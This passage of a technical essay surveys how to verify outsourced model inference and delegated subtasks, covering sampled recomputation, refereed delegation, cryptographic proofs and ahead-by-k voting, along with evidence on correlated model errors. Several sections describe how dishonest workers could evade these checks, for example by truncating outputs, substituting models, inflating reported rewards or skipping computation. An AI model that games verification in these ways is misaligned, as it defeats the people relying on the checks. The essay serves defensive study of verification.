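Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps separated a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens, but it can't check how the worker chose its tokens. Smaller changes are harder to catch. For one of the models, a temperature of 1.1 was difficult to tell from 1.0 when the honest machines used different types of GPU.

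These methods all require the verifier to have the model, so customers of closed models can't use them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets these customers recompute selected blocks inside secure hardware, with a tolerance that depends on the number format. They then have to trust the chip's maker.

### Outside machines in INTELLECT-2

The best-documented use of sampled recomputation is in Prime Intellect's 2025 training of INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Each round of training needed 4,096 attempted solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Anyone could volunteer a machine to generate these attempts, and the company's own machines used them to update the model.

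Producing the TOPLOC codes slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%. Validators checked a random subset of the files, usually within a minute. They also looked for shortcuts that TOPLOC would miss. Because long solutions take more computation, a worker might stop early, so the validators required each solution to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model assigned a probability above 0.1. They checked whether the tokens appeared to come from a smaller model. A formula based on each machine's address assigned the problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

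If a file failed, the validators rejected it, removed the machine that sent it from the pool, and penalized that machine. Jaghouar and colleagues give this rule but no count of rejected files, so the run shows that the checks were practical to run, but not how much cheating there was or how much of it they caught. The volunteers' machines also ran the code that the model wrote and reported rewards, the scores that training uses to tell good solutions from bad. The validators checked that these rewards were within set limits, but none of the listed checks recalculated them, so a machine could have reported a full score for a failed program and stayed within the limits.

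A later run, SYNTHETIC-2, produced 4 million samples. Some machines were too small to hold a whole model, so they worked in groups, with each machine running a few layers. If a group's final output passed, the system accepted everyone's work. If it failed, the system replayed the proofs stage by stage to find the first faulty machine. Prime Intellect reports that checking took a median of 25 times less work than redoing the job, and that the false-positive rate was 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. That rate is exactly 37 divided by 4 million, so the company seems to have counted every penalty as a mistake. The figure is reassuring for honest volunteers, but it doesn't measure how many cheats went undetected.

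### Two workers and a referee

Refereed delegation gives the same computation to two workers and recomputes almost nothing unless they disagree. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks.

Suppose one worker returns 84,000 for contract 63 and the other returns 48,000, although both claim to have run the same model with the same random seed. Each sends the referee a hash for every token it wrote. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data behind it changes. The workers' hashes first differ at the 26th token, so they send hashes of every operation the model performed for that token, and the referee finds the first one that differs. If the workers used different operations or inputs, the referee can settle the dispute from the model's definition and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee has to recompute just that operation.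 This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the company could be its own referee.

The referee always accepts the right output if at least one worker is honest, no matter how many others cheat. But if every worker returns the same wrong output, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that workers who share a data centre may also share faults.

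A tolerance doesn't help here, because two honest workers whose results differed by a rounding error would end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces every machine to add numbers in the same order. This made Llama-8B take 98% longer to run on an A100 GPU, so two workers together use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run. The library also needs 32-bit arithmetic, whereas commercial services commonly use 16 bits or fewer, so the overhead compared with a real service would be even higher. The method requires two parties to hold the model, which a closed provider won't usually allow.

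### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check an answer without the model or a second worker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's parameters. For each answer, it writes out the computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in them. Random challenges then test the equations in bulk, much as Freivalds' random column tests a whole matrix product. The provider generates the challenges by hashing its commitments, so it can't learn the challenges before it has fixed the values, and anyone can check the proof later.

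A zero-knowledge proof also hides the model's parameters. Repeated proofs without this property gradually reveal them. *Sable* (2026), whose proofs aren't zero-knowledge, estimates that a closed model's parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Checking a proof takes much less work than producing one. In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as doing it. Newer systems are better, but Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient one he knows of, still takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. At that rate, if reading a contract takes a second, proving all 200 readings would take four to five hours.

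The table compares the methods. The models and machines differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Cost to the worker | Cost to the checker | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC (Jaghouar and colleagues; Prime Intellect) | about 1% | 1/25 of the original work for each answer checked | a few bytes per token |
| Refereed delegation, Llama-8B (Arun and colleagues) | a second worker, and twice the time for both | one operation, if there is a dispute | a list of hashes |
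| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026)) | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 183 kB |
| Lighter scheme (same paper) | about 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | 3.4 MB |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B (Song) | 450 seconds | 10 milliseconds for a proof of this size | 8 MiB |
| Proofs of sampled chunks, large run (*Seal, Then Sample* (2026)) | 13.9 hours | 46 seconds | 4.3 MiB |

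The lighter scheme is fast because it reveals only the activations along a path through the network. Its security depends on an assumption about how well different models can be told apart by their internal values, which is weaker support than cryptography gives. In the large run of *Seal, Then Sample*, nearly all of the 13.9 hours went on running a whole-number copy of the model. Proving took 21 minutes because the system proved only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If a single chunk were false, the sample would have about a 3% chance of including it. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, so different machines can work on the proofs at the same time.

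Commercial services compute with rounded fractions, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, the whole-number copy may output a different one from the real service. An honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave. Song's prototype avoids this by checking small random blocks of the real computation, each with its own allowance for rounding.

Song acknowledges that this design, at its default setting, lets a provider skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. If the provider skips half or more, each random sample misses the bad work with probability at most 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 1/2¹⁰⁵. The prototype needs that many samples because a provider could privately try up to 2⁶⁴ versions of a false proof, looking for one that passes. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times the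 resources. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as swapping the whole model, spoil far more than half of the work. The system is a prototype by one independent researcher, and it is far from ready for everyday use because proving takes 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### An orchestrator that never handles the data

An orchestrator becomes a bottleneck in jobs with large files if every input and output passes through it. Augustine and colleagues let the workers pass data directly to each other. Their supervisor holds only the task graph and short digests of the data, starting with a digest from a trusted source.

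For a chain of subtasks, the supervisor picks a random worker for each step and tells it who has its input. The worker uses the digests to check the input before using it. If the input is wrong, the worker rejects it, and the supervisor gives the previous step to a new worker. The supervisor also replaces any worker that doesn't reply. It doesn't keep one worker for the whole chain, though that would be simpler, because a malicious worker could behave correctly until the last step and then spoil the result.

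With this arrangement, a malicious worker can waste its own turn and undo one finished step, so it delays the job by at most two rounds. If a fraction β of workers are malicious, n steps take about n/(1 − 2β) rounds at worst. For 20 steps and one malicious worker in 20, that is about 22 rounds. The full theorem covers chains with up to one malicious worker in 12. A panel of workers could vote on each output instead, but the panels would have to grow with the size of the job, and every member would need the whole input.

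A subtask with many inputs is more likely to go wrong because any of those inputs may be bad. If each subtask is connected to up to d others, the guarantee holds only if β, the fraction of malicious workers, shrinks slightly faster than 1/d². Adding all 200 contract amounts in one subtask would make d = 200, so, ignoring constants, fewer than one worker in 40,000 could be malicious. Adding the amounts in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, keeps d at about three.

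The theorems also assume that honest workers stay available as long as the supervisor needs them, which is optimistic for volunteers' computers. They further assume that checking an input takes far less work than producing it. Such checks exist for matrix products and sorting, but for a language model's output the closest substitute is probably TOPLOC-style recomputation, which checks something narrower.

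### What a valid proof establishes

A proof of inference shows that the stated computation ran, within the method's tolerance, but not that the answer is true. Even if all 200 readings came with valid proofs, the chance that every amount was right would still be one in 28,500, because the genuine model makes those errors itself. If the model always takes the pre-tax figure by mistake, each of those wrong readings will have a valid proof.

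A proof lets the company rely on its own tests of the model. If the model scored 95% on contracts with known amounts, the proof shows that the provider's answers come from that same model. Without a proof, the provider may be running a different model, and the 95% may not apply to its answers.

Even Song's proofs are incomplete for agents, because they don't cover whether external tools return true information or whether a model deliberately cuts its reasoning short. If an agent opens contract 63 on the provider's machine and the tool returns an altered file, the proof will correctly show that the model read 48,000 in it. The company can avoid the altered-file problem by putting the contract's text in the request, which the proof does cover.

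## Giving one subtask to several workers and counting votes

Replication means giving the same subtask to more than one worker. It can often correct the genuine model's misreadings, which a valid proof can't do. If one worker reads 48,000 in contract 63 and two others read 84,000, the orchestrator can accept 84,000 without opening the file. Replication needs no checker and no access to the model, and it works as long as the workers don't all make the same mistake.

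### The majority and its conditions

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could keep working when its parts sometimes fail. He proposed feeding the same inputs to three copies of a circuit and taking the output that at least two of them gave. If each copy errs independently with probability η, at least two err with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 0.725% for η = 5%.

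The part that takes the majority can fail too. If it fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η, the final output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), which is never below ε. In a machine with many layers, each layer's errors feed into the next. Von Neumann showed that if ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 1/2 and the output becomes meaningless, however reliable the original inputs were. If ε is 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%. His construction for protecting an arbitrary circuit needed a much lower ε, below 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with each added layer, so he called it impractical.

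ε is practically zero when the orchestrator compares numbers with an ordinary program. It is larger when a language model has to decide whether two answers agree.

In 1785, Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two answers, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it requires that each voter be right with the same probability p, above 1/2 (competence), and that one voter's mistake not make another's more likely (independence). Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, three voters reach the right verdict 65% of the time and 101 voters reach it 98% of the time, but with p = 0.4, the 101 voters are wrong 98% of the time.

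Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that the two conditions, independence and competence, are in tension, and that huge groups come out infallible only because of the premises. The worker that always misreads the same ten contracts is an example of this tension. Across the whole pile, its readings aren't independent, because a second reading fails on the same contracts as the first. If each contract is considered separately, the readings are independent, but the worker isn't competent on those ten, where its probability p of being right is zero.

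### Adding readings until one answer is ahead

According to Anderson, the volunteer-computing platform BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third, and it keeps adding computers until it has a quorum (a set number of matching results) or reaches a limit on attempts. Einstein@Home required three matching results from different volunteers' machines in its first year and two after that, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery*.

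Even a quorum of two cuts a project's capacity by at least half. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication. Once a machine has had enough consecutive results confirmed, the server replicates only some of its jobs, and fewer as the streak gets longer.

The primality cheat can get past a quorum, because two machines that both answer "composite" agree. Anderson suggests requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate steps of the calculation. In the contract job, the orchestrator could ask for the amount along with the page number and sentence where it appears.

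An orchestrator that uses a quorum also ignores votes for other answers. With a quorum of three, it accepts 84,000 whether the vote is 3–0 or 3–2, although 3–2 is much weaker evidence. It can instead keep adding readings until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

To calculate how reliable this is, suppose that each reading is right with probability p and that only one wrong answer is possible. The right answer's lead starts at zero. Each reading raises it by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with k dollars bets one dollar at a time until he has doubled his money or lost it all.

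Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, for some number j, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Every possible ending belongs to such a pair, and voting is certain to stop eventually, so these are also the odds that the accepted answer is right. If A is the probability that it is right, then

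A = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The expected number of calls follows from the average movement of the lead. Each reading raises the lead by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. When voting stops, the lead is k with probability A and −k otherwise, an average of k(2A − 1). The expected number of calls is therefore

k(2A − 1) / (2p − 1)

For the contracts, p = 0.95, so each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by 19. With k = 3, the odds that an accepted amount is right are 19³, or 6,859 to 1. Each contract takes about 3.3 calls, and the whole job takes about 667. The probability that all 200 amounts are right is 0.97. The table compares this with fixed majorities, assuming the orchestrator stops as soon as the remaining votes can't change the outcome.

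| Rule | Calls per contract | Chance all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1 | 0.000035 |
| Majority of 3 | 2.10 | 0.23 |
| Ahead by 2 | 2.21 | 0.58 |
| Majority of 5 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| Ahead by 3 | 3.33 | 0.97 |
| Majority of 7 | 4.21 | 0.96 |
| Ahead by 4 | 4.44 | 0.998 |

A majority of five takes nearly as many readings as a lead of three but is far less reliable, because it accepts 3–2 votes. The winner of a 3–2 vote leads by only one, so the odds that it is right are 19 to 1, the same as for a single reading. Under the ahead-by-3 rule, workers keep reading those contracts. This adds few readings overall because about 171 of the 200 contracts reach 3–0 immediately.

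If a correct total is worth $10,000, moving from k = 3 to k = 4 adds about $272 of expected value and requires 222 more readings, so it is worth doing if a reading costs less than about $1.20.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Wrong answers usually differ, and then the right one can win even if most votes are wrong. Suppose a worker reads the amount in a contract correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong amounts, each 10% of the time. Under the ahead-by-3 rule, the right amount is at least 4³, or 64, times as likely to be accepted as any given wrong one, so the rule accepts the right amount at least 91% of the time.

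Voting is common with language models too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. It also cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model improves. Yet the step from 95% to 99.985%, only about five points on a benchmark, would turn a job that needs 200 correct answers from an almost certain failure into a probable success.

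### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) tested ahead-by-k voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier tests found that leading models could write out the solution for five or six disks but almost always failed beyond that.

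Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every vote on every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Nothing else from earlier steps enters the prompt, so it stays short. For each step, the system collects votes until one answer is three votes ahead, then passes the winning position to the next step.

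They first ran several models on a random sample of steps to estimate p and the cost of each vote. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost for the whole job among OpenAI's models. A higher-priced reasoning model would have cost more even if it made no errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same step both times, which suggested its errors were close to independent.

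At one error per 1,000 steps, the formula gives almost no chance of a perfect run without voting, 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini and k = 3, and the run finished without an error. This was only one run, but it contained more than a million decisions.

MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes, and asks again. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten when responses exceeded about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where the rules allowed only one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

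So few responses were this long that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped more by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on only one or two steps in the whole run. It happened much more often when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them. An orchestrator is therefore better off asking again than guessing what a garbled reply meant, at least when calls are cheap.

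#### How the cost grows

To complete s subtasks without error with probability t, the required lead is

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For 200 contracts and a 95% target, the formula gives 2.8, so k = 3 is enough. For a million contracts, it gives 5.7, so k = 6. The larger job has 5,000 times as many contracts but needs only twice as many readings per contract. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of readings grows in proportion to s ln s. The votes for a step can run in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to s.

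Giving each worker several steps at once changes this, because two votes then agree only if the whole sequence matches. With m steps per call, the amount of work is roughly proportional to s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)), which grows exponentially with m. If each worker read 20 contracts per call and only identical lists counted as agreement, the job would take about 2.65 times as many readings as with one contract per call. With 100 contracts per call, it would take 160 times as many.

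The company could avoid that by voting on each amount in the list separately. This doesn't work for the Towers of Hanoi, because one different move changes every position after it.

#### What the puzzle leaves out

The task was unusually well suited to voting. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each step had exactly one correct move, so a program could count identical answers, and the researchers, who knew every correct move, could measure p. A short program can also solve the whole puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this last objection but reply that they wanted to test execution over many steps, not to solve the puzzle.

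In a smaller experiment, MAKER had to find its own subtasks. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This task was less predictable than the one in the larger experiment, but each problem still had an exact answer.

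### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

A second puzzle shows how much voting depends on the competence condition. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried ahead-by-3 voting on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row. The optimal solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 12 checkers of each colour need only 168 moves. They again supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each step.

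With 11 checkers of each colour, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12, the model succeeded only 16% of the time even with voting. It was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. It usually went wrong by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour when writing out the new position.

On steps like these, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The contract that a worker reads correctly only 10% of the time has the same problem. If the wrong readings all give the same amount, the ahead-by-3 rule accepts the correct amount about once in 730 attempts. In 73% of attempts, the first three readings agree on the wrong amount, so the orchestrator sees a unanimous vote and has no reason to escalate.

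Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, a system called LEAD, first collects several answers for a single step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks the model for the next eight steps, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. It discards any continuation that contradicts the move already made, then votes on the current step using the remaining ones. Looking ahead sometimes exposes a mistake, because a position with a missing checker soon leads to contradictions. Starting one step earlier also helps, since the model may get a hard step right that it gets wrong when it starts there.

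LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% with 12 checkers and reached 76% with 13, but it used four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The advice to make subtasks as small as possible therefore has limits. Smaller subtasks are easier to vote on, but a worker may need to see some of the surrounding work to notice its own mistake.

A unanimous vote can still be wrong. With 17 checkers on the board, GPT-5.2 agreed on wrong answers so often that the researchers raised the first round to 70 votes to expose disagreements. They also suggest numbering the checkers or the board positions, which might remove the hard steps, but they haven't tested this.

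### Counting answers that differ in form

An orchestrator has to decide which answers count as the same before it can count votes. For the contracts, a program can convert "84,000", "€84.000,00" and "eighty-four thousand euros" into one number and currency. Without this conversion, if half of the correct readings come in one form and half in another, the ahead-by-3 rule will still almost always accept a correct amount, but it will take about 9.5 calls per contract instead of 3.3, because neither form can easily get three votes ahead of the other.

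Rounding can also make correct scientific results differ slightly, so BOINC lets each project supply a validator, a function that decides whether two results are close enough. But when a validator uses a tolerance, how it groups matching results can depend on which result arrives first. With a tolerance of 5, for example, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108.

In some physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until two valid results look unrelated. For these simulations, BOINC sends every copy of a job to computers of the same type, which should produce identical results. This makes agreement easy to test, but it also makes the copies more likely to share a fault.

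For an answer with several parts, the orchestrator can vote on each part. It can then end up with a combination that no worker proposed. Suppose three workers report these figures for a contract:

| | Before tax | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 70,000 | 14,000 | 84,000 |
| Worker 2 | 70,000 | 7,000 | 77,000 |
| Worker 3 | 63,000 | 14,000 | 77,000 |
| Majority | 70,000 | 14,000 | 77,000 |

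Each worker's figures add up, but the majority's don't. The orchestrator should vote only on the first two figures and calculate the total itself.

Counting votes on free-text answers usually requires a language model to group them by meaning. Meyerson and colleagues suggest this as an extension, but their million-step run used only exact matches. If the grouping model separates equivalent answers, it mostly wastes calls. Merging different answers is worse, because votes for right and wrong answers are then counted together. For example, the model might treat "84,000 before tax" and "84,000 after tax" as the same answer.

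Von Neumann's ε matters again here because the grouping model can make errors too. If it causes a wrong decision on 1% of the contracts, the chance that all 200 amounts are right is at most about 0.13, however many readings the orchestrator collects. The ahead-by-k formula doesn't include this error, so its estimate of 0.97 would be far too high.

Exact matching can help the right answer win by splitting the votes for wrong ones. In the MAKER run, step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other step. Two groups of wrong answers had the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates. A model that grouped answers by move alone would have combined their votes against the correct answer.

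Research summaries have no single answer to vote on, so one option is to have another model combine them into a final version. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this with complete records of several agents' runs, including what their tools returned. Its instructions tell the combining model to "count evidence, not trajectories", to look for the steps where the agents diverged, and to trust a tool's output over an agent's interpretation of it. If nine workers guess 48,000 after failing to open contract 63, and a tenth opens it and finds 84,000, the combining model should choose 84,000.

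That would be the right decision, but it is a judgement about evidence, not a vote. The formulas can no longer calculate how reliable an answer is when ten workers agree on it, and the result is only as reliable as the model that combines their answers. The orchestrator has to measure that model's errors on jobs with known answers, as it would for any other checker.

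## When workers make the same mistake

Ahead-by-3 voting gives the contract job a 0.97 chance of a faultless result only if the workers' errors are independent. Suppose 2% of contracts have wording that every worker misreads the same way, such as an after-tax amount that appears only in an annex. Each worker can still be right 95% of the time if it makes fewer random errors on the other contracts. But about four of the 200 amounts will stay wrong however many votes the orchestrator collects. The chance that a batch of 200 contains no misleading contract is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, and no voting rule can raise the chance of a faultless result above that. The expected value of the job falls from about $9,700 to less than $180.

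### What a correlated vote is worth

The correlation between two workers' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both workers always fail on the same subtasks. If each worker is wrong on a fraction e of the subtasks, and both are wrong on a fraction b, then

ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Two contract readers with independent errors would both be wrong on 0.25% of contracts. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, they are both wrong on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many.

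The average of N independent votes has 1/N of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N instead. Setting this equal to 1/n gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent votes (Nitarach, 2026, *Model Capability Dominates*). At the same correlation, a hundred votes would be worth 3.3, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/ρ.

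The effective number doesn't show whether the vote will end up right. In the job with misleading contracts, ρ is about 0.39. Workers that always read 175 of the contracts correctly and read the other 25 correctly 60% of the time also average 95%, and their ρ is about 0.37, but enough votes will correct nearly all their errors. If the orchestrator keeps reading each contract until one answer is 16 votes ahead, the chance that all 200 amounts are right is 0.96, though each difficult contract takes about 80 readings. Aksu proves that in majority voting, shared errors put a permanent floor under the error rate only if they sometimes push the workers' chance of being right below one half. Otherwise, they only increase the number of votes needed.

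### The error floor

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) calculates the floor for questions with two possible answers. In its model, each worker has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. One part of the score is shared by all the workers and reflects things such as how clearly the contract is written. The other part is specific to each worker. With infinitely many workers, the individual parts cancel out and the shared part decides the vote. If the shared part is low enough that more than half of the workers answer wrongly, even the best way of combining the votes can't recover the right answer.

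Let r be the correlation between two workers' hidden scores. The share of questions that stay wrong is then

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For the contract readers, e is 5% and Φ⁻¹(e) is −1.645. If r = 0.64, dividing by 0.8 gives −2.056, and the floor is 2%, or four contracts in 200.

This formula uses the correlation between workers' scores, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their errors. For workers that are wrong 5% of the time, a score correlation of 0.64 produces an error correlation of only about 0.31. Using 0.31 in the formula would give a floor of 0.16%, about twelve times too low.

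Turkmen and colleagues fitted their model to 12 language models' answers to medical questions and found an average r of 0.55. Their best combination of five models was wrong on 16.3% of the questions, hardly better than the best single model, which was wrong on about 17%.

### How similar models' errors are

Repeated answers from one model tend to be the most alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. For any given question, a model's answers scattered independently around their average, but that average was off. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, compared with 1.65 for thirty answers from different models.

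Anthropic's agents also tended to make the same choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When a swarm had to build something impressive, over half of the agents built either ray tracers or self-compiling compilers, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another test, agents sharing a limited system all flooded it with requests, and one run had 2.4 million job requests but only 117 accepted jobs. These agents ran on the same model with similar instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory. Similar choices also aren't necessarily errors, since a branch has no correct name.

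The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, which had more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

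Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors affect checkers too. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own.

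*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right.

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and an orchestrator can't identify the best model without an answer key. The vote trailed the best model partly because the weakest, which scored 57.7%, had an equal vote. Manrique and colleagues also say the group "knows" the answer because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7% by the same measure.

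Other studies measure the correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of ten judges. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found a correlation of 0.68 between answers from the same model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had a correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, a range taken from earlier research on different questions. The table applies the formula for the effective number of votes to each result.

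| Workers | Average correlation | Votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | about 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 forecasting models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 4 models from different families (Liu) | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 9 judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

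### Using different models

Liu's experiments are the strongest evidence for mixing models. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a majority vote among four models, with one answer each, was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for 32 answers from a single model. Some of the four may have been better at mathematics than the single model, but even when Liu matched the voters' accuracy and number, different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

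Kohli found almost no benefit from combining nine judges, which together were right on 72.0% of the items, while the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

The kind of answer probably explains much of the difference. In the mathematics competition, wrong answers can be almost any number, so they rarely coincide. Kohli's judges had only three labels to choose from, so two judges that were both wrong often chose the same one. In Liu's own results, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the questions in a general-knowledge test with up to ten options, but on none of the competition problems. For contracts, the rate of matching errors is probably somewhere in between, because a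 wrong reading is usually another figure from the same page.

The developer's name is a poor guide to which models to combine. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than an auditor from the same family did. The best results came from pairing a model that tended to withhold verdicts with one that gave them readily, though the study compared only six arrangements. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in a group of forecasters. It ranked third in accuracy, but its errors were the least similar to the other models' errors.

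Choosing workers only for how much they differ can also backfire. Turkmen and colleagues tested a selection rule that penalised any overlap between models' answers, and it added several weak models to the group. Their own rule, which chose models that were both accurate and informative, did better.

If several workers run on related models, the orchestrator can take a vote within each model family and then count one vote per family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that this helps when one family has far more members than the others, provided each family is usually right.

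### Using different prompts

Giving one model different instructions, in the hope of getting different errors, did not clearly improve results in an experiment by Nitarach. The experiment used 50 olympiad-level problems from AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. The system made eight attempts at each problem and took a weighted majority vote. With one standard prompt, it solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Nitarach then gave some of the attempts other prompts, which told the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight attempts used one of these alternatives, the scores were between 36 and 39.

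None of the mixtures clearly helped. Nitarach also claims that more variety made results worse, but the standard prompt's scores varied by about 1.7 from run to run, so single runs can't establish that.

The paper's explanation is also unsound. Nitarach estimated the correlation separately for each problem, found it slightly negative every time, and concluded that different prompts had nothing left to improve. But with N votes, that estimator gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the votes are, which is −0.14 for eight votes. It calculates the model's accuracy on each problem from the same votes, so the result can't show that every attempt tends to go wrong on some problems.

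Kohli's results support the practical conclusion better. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the figure to 1.9.

### Using different evidence or methods

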